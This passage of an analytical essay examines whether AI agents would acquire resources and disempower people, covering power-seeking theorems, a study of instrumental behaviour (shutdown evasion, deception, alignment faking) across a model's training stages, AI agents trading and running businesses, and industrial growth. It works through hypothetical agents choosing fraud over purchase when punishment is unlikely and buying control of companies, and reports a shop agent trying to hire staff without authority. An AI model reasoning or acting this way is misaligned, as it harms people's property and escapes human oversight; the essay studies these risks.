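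Thorstad's working paper criticises the Bit Universe example because its weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. He sees no reason to expect the designers to give humanity a low weight, and points out that with a high one the agent would move resources *into* the human region. That is a fair criticism of the example as a forecast, but a high weight would give people a region full of 1s, which helps only if they want 1s. He also considers the results for indifferent agents unsurprising, comparing them to his own indifference to the welfare of the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The results may be unsurprising, but they show that an indifferent agent can have reason to use up a resource even if it can be converted into only one thing the agent wants, as beans can into coffee.

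### Power when the goal is unknown

The models so far specify the agent's goal, but the broader thesis concerns agents whose goals we don't know. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave it an influential early formulation in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They defined an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. They then proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to keep options open. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including most that are unrelated to the game's usual score.

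This model doesn't represent resources separately, so it has no rule for converting one into another. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad attacks the method of counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard these states as much the same, but then we can no longer infer much from the number of states about whether it would resist shutdown.

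The argument for resources can avoid this problem by assuming more about the goal. An agent that wants paperclips gets none from being switched off or from Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep there are, so it has reason to avoid both. This requires the agent to want something in the outside world, which is a substantive assumption but a reasonable one for an AI that people build to do useful work.

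Tarsney's theorem about choosing a wider set of lotteries applies more directly to resources, because money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's options in every direction. But he also proves that if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, no ranking of its possible situations can both compare every pair and reliably predict which it would choose.

The proof uses two kinds of control, and which one gives an agent more power depends on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With the first kind, the agent can rule out one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other three. With the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first kind, which guarantees it a good outcome, while the second gives it one with probability 5/6.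 An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Partial conversion creates the same difficulty for resources. Suppose, as before, that a tonne of iron takes 4 megawatt-hours of electricity and 2 tonnes of ore. One site offers 400 megawatt-hours and 20 tonnes of ore, and another offers 100 megawatt-hours and 50 tonnes. The first can produce 10 tonnes of iron and have 360 megawatt-hours left for computing, while the second can produce 25 tonnes and have no electricity left. An agent that wants iron should choose the second site, and one that wants to run computers should choose the first. Under total fungibility, an agent could turn either bundle into any mixture it liked, so the larger total would be better whatever the agent wanted. Graded fungibility can therefore make it harder to predict which resources an unknown agent would seek,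 even when it would certainly seek some.

In response to his own result, Tarsney argues that the rankings become more informative near the extremes. An agent would want the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, whatever its goal, unless gaining it meant giving up a great deal or the agent's prospects were already excellent. If future AIs instead live among many rivals, as powerful people do now, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting their behavior. Advanced conversion would make near-absolute power easier to imagine, but an agent might also approach it by controlling existing institutions and machines.

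Power in his sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. He describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't defer, he expects power to be at least partly rivalrous. Space and sunlight are rivalrous too, since two agents can't both use all of them.

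### Useful but not worth pursuing

Like Thorstad, Gallow objects that an agent needn't pursue everything it would find useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail.

Gallow investigates what rationality alone would lead an agent to pursue by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. He assumes that we expect her to like every possible world equally, that she is as likely to like a world more than expected as less, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others. He then proves that in any one-off choice, she is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. If her options are to dig a mine or do nothing, she is equally likely to prefer either, however much iron the mine would yield,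 because she might dislike mines.

When Sia has three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. If she knows what an option will lead to, its value to her is how much she likes that outcome, which could be very high or very low. If an option could lead to many outcomes, the highs and lows tend to average out. The more certain option is therefore more likely to be her favourite, and also more likely to be the one she likes least. In one of his examples, her chances of choosing each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

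He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. But he finds none specifically towards survival, resources or better technology, and concludes that these results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

Gallow's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that Sia's attitudes to different worlds are unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds equally if they have the same number of paperclips, even if only one has a mine. The mine matters to that agent only because of what it yields, and the odds of digging depend on the net gain. Real goals tend to have this structure, because wanting something usually means not caring about many other details. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include this structure in their model through indifference, but Gallow does not.

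Some people say that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something you don't want, so assuming that costs are low for Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, means assuming something about her desires. This is only partly right. Her desires determine whether she minds digging, but not whether a solar panel returns more energy than it takes to make. An agent that uses energy only to get more energy should leave a source alone if extraction takes 1.1 units for every unit it returns, whatever the agent ultimately wants the energy for.

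Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. The danger exists if the agents people actually build seek resources, even if most possible agents would not.

### How far the agent would go

An agent that is likely to pursue resources might still stop early. As Thorstad objected, the argument also requires agents to go far enough to disempower humanity permanently, a claim he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*.

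An agent that is indifferent to people decides how far to convert resources largely by comparing what it gains with what it uses up. Whether it stops before catastrophe depends on how quickly the gains shrink, how much more each further conversion uses up, and how effectively people can resist.

Thorstad describes two ways an agent's concern for people could fail. The agent might give disempowerment far too little weight, or it might value some other goal so highly that achievable gains outweigh the harm. He calls the second "rapid swamping", and how easily it happens depends on how much the agent can achieve. For example, an agent might be willing to give up 10²⁰ paperclips rather than disempower humanity. At a gram each, those would take 100 trillion tonnes of metal, far more than people have ever mined. The 10⁵⁵ paperclips in Arbital's argument would outweigh this agent's concern, but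 with anything like today's industry it couldn't make close to 10²⁰. Partial conversion is therefore much more reassuring about agents with some concern for people than about agents with none.

Thorstad doubts that ordinary training would produce the more dangerous kinds. He imagines himself choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. We learn little from counting possible goals unless we know how training selects among them. Turner and colleagues acknowledged part of this point, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspected it might be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

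### Evidence from one model's training

We can at least observe how training changes current systems, although few studies have followed it step by step. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The versions came from three successive stages of training: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics or coding problems. If optimising for an objective encourages instrumental behaviour, RLVR is a natural place to look for it.

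The researchers gave each version the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.5 as instrumental behaviour.

| Stage of training | Share of responses that counted | 95% confidence interval |
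|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting level. The peak may be partly noise, since the versions tested just before and after it scored 34% and 38%, and a single task moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The overall fall is more convincing, because 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental behaviour between the first version and the last, while 3 started. The abstract and the main text give slightly different p-values for the decline, but all are below 0.05. The rate for a larger 32-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, although the researchers tested only its first and last versions.

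How much behaviour counted as instrumental also depended on which model judged it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average, 55% at the peak and 88% at the end. The researchers tested whether harmful-sounding wording in the prompts could explain the decline, but removing a simple measure of that wording left the difference unchanged.

The researchers suggest that getting a mathematics problem right gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself, and that RLVR may narrow its behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that earn rewards. They also note that the model might merely have become less likely to express instrumental reasoning. Another possibility is that the model had learned to reason at greater length and reached the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per response before it proposed anything.

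Acquiring resources isn't one of the benchmark's six categories, though hacking and self-copying are similar. The tasks were also written scenarios in which the model had nothing real to gain, so we can't infer from the falling rate what it would do if it could gain something by breaking into a computer.

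## Money: buying what cannot be converted

Omohundro's chess robot can't turn a pile of sand into a chess tutor or a chess book, but with enough money it can hire a tutor and buy a book. The tutor has already spent years learning the game and the publisher already has a printing press, so the robot only has to pay for the results.

Omohundro also proposes a resource balance principle, under which an agent should divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each purpose adds the same amount to its expected utility. If another dollar on lessons would win the robot more games than another dollar on computing, it should move money from computing to lessons until that is no longer true. Money suits this rule well because the robot can divide it finely and decide late what to spend it on.

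Buying can replace physical conversion in industry too. The agent with 400 megawatt-hours of electricity and 100 tonnes of ore could make only 50 tonnes of iron before it ran out of ore. Suppose electricity sells for $50 a megawatt-hour and ore for $100 a tonne. The agent can sell 100 megawatt-hours for $5,000, buy 50 tonnes of ore and make 75 tonnes of iron. The trade has the same effect as converting electricity into ore. Buying can also be quick, so the delay *T* in the net-gain formula may be a few days instead of the years it takes to open a mine.

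### Where buying stops working

An agent can buy something only if the owner agrees to sell, and some people won't sell their home at any price. The agent also needs other people to respect its ownership afterwards. A bank balance is worth something because the bank and the courts honour it. If they stop, the balance becomes worthless, whereas a heap of iron would keep its physical properties.

Large purchases also push up prices. Suppose a metal costs $100 a tonne, plus $10 for every thousand tonnes that the agent buys in a year. If it buys 10,000 tonnes, it pays $200 a tonne, or $2 million. If it buys 20,000, it pays $300 a tonne, or $6 million, which is three times the money for twice as much metal. The net gain from buying therefore shrinks as the agent grows, even if every seller is willing.

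Money also cannot buy more than the economy can make. A buyer with unlimited funds could get every memory chip the world's factories produce this year, but no more. High prices encourage manufacturers to build new factories, which takes years. In the meantime, the buyer can get more only by leaving less for everyone else.

### Agents with bank accounts

People already let AI agents spend money. OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that can make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI first limited them to a $100 plan, then opened them in December to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

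Agents can also bargain with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), they traded the belongings of 69 employees, striking 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without anyone approving the individual trades. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. It sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold it for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. An agent that bargains well might therefore gain a growing share of what people own through deals that nobody objects to.

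Running a business has proved harder. Anthropic also let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare after the company gave the agent better tools and procedures. A person still checked every purchase, and staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas, such as an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, the agent also tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, which built the shop's equipment and software, later told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think people could do much better than the vending agent.

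Andon Labs also gave an agent based on Google's Gemini $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent hired staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In its first few weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of the budget. It was still losing money in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café made in sales.

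*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each started five real businesses. All 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and just over three days. Together they made 12 sales, took in about $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised heavily and lost an average of $203.

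Three days is too short to judge a business, and human founders often lose money at first too. But even the weakest conclusion of the resource-acquisition argument, that an agent ends up with more than it started with, requires the agent to find something that returns more than it costs. Except when running a vending machine, these agents haven't shown that they can do this by honest trade. They were also pursuing goals that people had given them, so the experiments are evidence about what agents can do with money, but not about whether an agent would seek it for its own purposes.

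### The memory-chip shortage

A buyer can harm people by outbidding them, even if it never deals with them. The current shortage of memory chips is an example, although the buyers are companies, not AIs pursuing their own goals. They include Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, according to the market research firm IDC (2025), and they want high-bandwidth memory for the processors in AI data centres. The manufacturers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have shifted their limited factory space towards it. IDC calls this a zero-sum game, because a silicon wafer used for data-centre memory can't also be used for memory in a mid-range phone.

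A year later, IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available capacity for both working memory and storage chips. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, reports that IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, while shipments fall 14% and then 12.6%. The firm doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028.

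The average price overstates how much the price of a given phone has risen. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains why with a shop that sells equal numbers of $150 and $450 phones, at an average of $300. If the cheap phone disappears and everyone buys the other, the average rises by half although neither phone's price has changed. But someone with only $150 to spend can no longer buy a phone there. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. It expects total shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but only 4.5% in Western Europe. Popal and Jeronimo (2026), also of IDC, think the change may be permanent for phones under $100, because memory is unlikely to return to its old price.

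Economists call this kind of harm a pecuniary externality, meaning a side effect that reaches people through prices. They often don't count it as a market failure, because chip makers gain what phone buyers lose. That is a fair point about total wealth, but the people who lose are often poorer than the people who gain.

The companies can leave people without phones by outbidding phone makers for memory, even if none of them wants that outcome. An AI indifferent to people could do the same, and the consequences would be much worse if it were buying farmland or electricity. People can put off replacing a phone, but if food prices double, a household that spends 60% of its income on food can't buy the same food even if it gives up everything else.

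### Trade or seizure

An agent that wants something might take it instead of paying for it. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall expected a powerful AI to behave ethically to gain from trade, and another AI researcher, Mark Waser, argued that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals. But in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own model, agents trade only while trading gains them more than force would.

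To compare the two, suppose that buying something costs a price *p*. Seizing it costs *f* in force or fraud, plus the chance of punishment *q* times the size of the punishment *x*, plus *L*, the value of the future trade that the agent loses when people stop dealing with it. An agent that is indifferent to the owner does better by seizing if

f + qx + L < p.

Suppose a plot of land costs $1 million. Taking it by fraud would cost $50,000, the punishment would cost $3 million, and the lost trade would be worth $500,000. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the expected cost of fraud is $1.15 million, so the agent should buy the land. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is only $700,000, so the agent should commit the fraud.

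Hall and Waser are therefore right about an agent that people can punish and that needs what they sell. The café agent, for example, can't make coffee without its baristas. Hall and Waser's case is weaker for an agent that can evade punishment or has little further use for human partners, perhaps because its factories run without workers.

The economic theory of trade seems to imply a better outcome for people than this. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

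| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Work to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Work to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia's work falls to 25 hours and Sylvania's to 45.

However, Sylvania's gain from trade is limited. Freedonia takes 36 minutes to make a hot dog and 16 minutes to make a bun, so it would never trade more than 2.25 buns for a hot dog. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour, so they can get at most 2.25 buns an hour by trading, compared with 1.5 by baking. If Sylvanians need 3 buns for every hour they can work, they will starve even if they trade.

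Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses. The usual arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist, but once there were cars, a horse's work wasn't always worth the hay it needed to live. Comparative advantage doesn't protect anyone's land either. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them where they were, but the land may have been worth more to Europeans than the labour of the people living on it. In the hot-dog example, trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's kitchens would save it two, after subtracting losses from the fight, an indifferent Freedonia would seize them.

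The comparison with horses works better for wages than for property, because horses never owned any. A person whose labour is worth nothing can still live on rent, dividends or a state pension if somebody enforces their claim to it. Native Americans had claims to their land too, and settlers and their governments often didn't honour those claims.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Workers' share of all income approaches zero, though their wages needn't. An accountant could still earn about $50 an hour if replacing them took computing power worth $50 an hour, but only about $1 if that computing power were worth $1.

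Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, gives a reason to worry about the lower figure. If AI workers multiply faster than the machinery, land and other things they work with, each additional worker adds less, and the wage that a person can command for the same work falls. A standard textbook formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. It makes the wage proportional to

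A·(K/L)^(1/3),

where *L* is the total amount of labour, human and artificial, *K* is the machinery and land it works with, and *A* is the level of technology. The table assumes that an AI can replace a person in any job and that *K* doesn't change.

| Increase in total labour | Wage compared with today, at the same level of technology | Improvement in technology that would cancel the fall |
|---|---|---|
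| 10 times | 46% | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 22% | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 10 times |

Few people could live on a tenth of their present wage at today's prices. But the assumption about *K* is pessimistic, because a workforce a thousand times larger would build many machines and probably improve technology too, though land would be much harder to increase.

Whether a wage is enough to live on also depends on prices. Someone earning $1 an hour could live comfortably if AI cut the cost of a week's food and housing to $10. AI could plausibly cut prices that much for goods whose price is mostly labour, but food and housing also need land and energy, and people would be bidding for those against everyone who wanted them for data centres and factories. So wages could fall below subsistence even while most manufactured goods became very cheap. Neither economist's argument depends on AI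 having its own goals, since companies using obedient AI workers could have the same effect.

### Buying control

People whose wages don't cover their needs might have to sell what they own, and an AI with money could buy it. How much the AI could acquire depends on how much faster its wealth grows than everyone else's. Suppose an agent starts with one millionth of the world's wealth and earns 20% a year, while the total grows by 3%. It would own a tenth of everything after about 75 years, or after about 31 years if it earned 50%. In practice, its returns would probably fall as it grew, because it would run out of good investments and push up the price of the rest.

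The agent can control a company for less money than it would take to buy all of it, because a bare majority of the voting shares is usually enough. If that company holds a bare majority of a second one, the agent controls the second company after paying for only about a quarter of it. The agent could also lend to governments, fund political campaigns and employ large numbers of people. People could lose much of their influence over what happens to them in these ways, even if every sale was legal and voluntary.

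But all of this depends on people continuing to recognise the agent's claims. A government can freeze its accounts, tax its fortune or forbid AIs to control companies. An agent that relies on money therefore has some reason to keep banks and courts working, which also protects people who own property. It has just as much reason to influence who runs those institutions. To make people's loss of control last, the agent would have to prevent them from taking the property back, which would be hard with money alone while people still ran the police, the army and the power stations.

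## Industrial capacity: growth through mines, factories and robots

An agent with mines, factories and power stations that ran without people would depend much less on anyone honouring its bank balance. It could make machines from ore and electricity, then use those machines to make more. A mine can produce ore, a smelter can turn the ore into metal, a machine shop can turn the metal into parts, and an assembly plant can turn the parts into robots that dig another mine. Each plant accepts only certain materials and makes only certain products, but together they can reproduce the whole group, even if no machine in it can copy itself.

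An agent could therefore gather resources on a very large scale through specialised supply chains, if the machines as a group build new machines faster than the old ones wear out. The danger to people would depend heavily on how fast this happens.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose a set of machines takes a time *T* to make a second set of the same value, and both sets then go on making more. After a time *t*, capacity has grown by a factor of

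2^(t/T).

| Doubling time *T* | Growth in 5 years | Growth in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,024 times | About 1 million times |
| 1 year | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 5 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 23 years | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

The bottom row shows an economy that grows by 3% a year. Factories that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in a decade if nothing limited them. That is much slower than the tabletop machine Omohundro described, which would copy itself in an hour.

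Wear lengthens *T*. If machines produce new machines worth 70% of the existing stock each year, and the owner reinvests everything as it appears, capacity doubles in about 12 months. If 10% of the stock also wears out each year, doubling takes about 14 months. Wear delays slow producers much more. Machines that produce only 20% of their value a year would double in three and a half years without wear, but in seven years if 10% wore out annually. If 20% wore out annually, the stock would never grow.

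A shortage of a single part can also limit how fast production grows. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A fairly basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if all of them went into humanoids.

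At the present pace, robot production would reach this limit after five doublings, or two and a half years. If the supply of reducers then doubled every two years, roughly as current expansion plans imply, robot output would also double every two years, however many assembly plants there were. The limit can be raised, because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips and engineers can design robots with simpler hands. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

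### Forethought's three stages

The best-known account of how this growth might unfold is *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect the growth to begin after AI has taken over most cognitive work, because there is less data on physical tasks and because robots take time to build. They divide the growth into three stages.

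In the stage Davidson and Hadshar call *AI-directed human labour*, AI tells people how to do physical work. Workers might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI could watch and advise them, while the same AI reorganised the factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and that better-run firms would triple output. Office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold. This increase could happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

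The next stage is *fully autonomous robot factories*, where machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $500 million of value a year would take two years to reproduce its own value, and US manufacturing as a whole has about that ratio. They think better management by AI would shorten this by a factor of two to four, giving a doubling time of a year or less.

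The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night, and twice as well as a labourer who earns $40,000 a year. Its work is therefore worth $240,000 a year and would pay for a second robot in five months. But today's price reflects the rent on existing factories. A fast-growing robot population would have to build new ones quickly, which raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years. Removing the cost of human designers and managers brings it back to about one year. But the appendix ends by putting the initial doubling time at "a few years", so "about a year" should be read as a rough figure.

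Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Based on evidence from other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the first nine doublings would take five years and three months instead of nine years. Any number of further doublings would fit into the next nine months, so the pattern must break down at some point. Their most aggressive extrapolation reaches a doubling time of less than a second, but they don't rely on it. They take days or weeks as the limit on doubling time because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

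Davidson and Hadshar's last stage is *nanotechnology*, in which very small machines build a very wide range of structures. They expect it to be faster because small things, such as bacteria, take less time to build. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast with Davidson, describes this stage as atomically precise manufacturing, which makes it close to the molecular nanotechnology Drexler proposed.

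### What industrial data suggest

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replaces these rough estimates with data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, with figures for the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. These data are enough to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. The calculation uses American production methods from 2017 and changes only who does the work.

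The first part of Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. In this table, the factories run around the clock except during maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Plus robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plus poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
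| Plus construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus goods and services for people | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row makes the largest difference. People running an economy for their own benefit would use much of its output to house, feed and entertain themselves. An indifferent agent that owned the factories and no longer needed workers would have no reason of its own to do that, so its economy could grow at nearly twice the rate.

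Poorer ores would slow growth only slightly. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Because mining is such a small part of the economy, these increases and the smaller ones for other minerals would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77. Oil is a more serious problem, because building four times today's stock of equipment and structures would use up most of the remaining oil. At the costs Binder expects for 2030, an economy that ran on solar power and batteries instead would double in about 18 months.

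These are maximum rates for an economy that already concentrates on making more of itself. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with about 1% of American output now. That shift would take time, and Binder estimates that electricity generation would first double about four years after AGI arrived, then double again in another two.

Other changes could speed up growth without new inventions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices and other things that factories need only because people work there, replaces long-lasting equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back some older production methods. A 1947 steel mill used more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

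At such speeds, construction delays matter more. If machines produce a fraction *a* of their own value each year, and each new one starts work after a delay *L*, the growth rate *g* satisfies

g = a·e^(−gL).

With *a* at 0.7 and no delay, the doubling time is a year. A two-year delay raises it to two years. If the machines became ten times as productive with the same delay, the doubling time would fall only to about eight and a half months.

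These calculations also cast doubt on the tenfold gain from AI-directed labour. Binder reports that the best tenth of manufacturing plants get at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, but attributes only about a third of the gap to things AI could fix, such as management. The rest comes from pricing, location and measurement error. A threefold gain from better-run firms therefore looks optimistic, though it has little effect on the long-run growth rate.

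### Growth without the nanotechnology stage

Growth might become very fast even if nobody built anything atom by atom. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment, counting everything it uses indirectly. The slowest industry limits how fast the whole economy can grow. Machine-tool makers take about a month. In an economy that runs on today's solar panels, electricity generation takes about 19 months, far longer than any other industry.

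Binder then designs a lighter solar power system, with thin plastic panels that last only a year, and estimates that energy production could double every ten days to a month. The design excludes atomically precise manufacturing, but it uses solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder also concedes that robots and computer chips, with their long supply chains, might hold the economy back more than energy would. A reader of the series made a cruder estimate for a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its normal size and got a doubling time of about five weeks. Both results are estimates rather than demonstrations, but they suggest that manufacturing could improve a lot on today's factories without nanomachines.

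Even at one doubling a year, autonomous factories could support very large acquisition, given enough land and energy. They could also support disempowerment. Binder points out that military strength depends on industry, and that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. A government with autonomous factories would need them much less, just as rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their people. An AI that controlled the factories would have the same advantage.

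Autonomous factories give an agent almost no reason to dismantle people, because the factories need particular inputs and human bodies are poor sources of nearly all of them. An adult contains about 4 grams of iron, which a smelter could get from less than 10 grams of good ore.

### The case for slow growth

Economists who have studied automation mostly expect something far less dramatic. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, where doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. Even if machines did every task but one in unlimited quantities, output would still be limited by how much of the remaining task people could do. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

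They fit this model to American data since 1950 and run it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

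Binder's calculation has no weak links because it makes the big assumption that AI does every job. The two forecasts also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti model everything a modern economy produces, whereas an economy built to make machines could do without babysitters, lawyers and singers. It would need machines to take over mining, construction, smelting, assembly and repair. Binder adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent rapid growth, but a weaker argument that people would lose control, since an agent would still depend on them for the remaining task.

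Today's robots give the sceptics some support. Denain and Rivière report that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, but at the current growth rate annual production takes eight years to double. A car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Even with huge government funding during the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

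Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 for everyone to want one, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, though more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Billions of people do physical work, so robots would replace them slowly at first. But if production reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, the billionth robot would be built in the seventh year. Their forecast assumes that ordinary human engineers and workers run the factories, and largely leaves out robots that build robots.

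Computer chips may be harder to scale up than robots. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggests that the most advanced chip factories could become the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replies that chips make up only a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so it could afford to build many more chip factories. The shortage of memory chips shows that money doesn't solve such problems quickly, but a delay of a few years wouldn't limit growth permanently.

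Limited demand could slow growth while people are the customers, unless governments were in an arms race. Another reader raises this concern, pointing out that nobody needs a new car every other day. But an agent that built factories for its own purposes would not need customers.

### Extinction as a side effect of industry

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts AI catastrophes by who, if anyone, means to kill: states, institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. Its story for the "nobody" category describes how growth of this kind could kill everyone.

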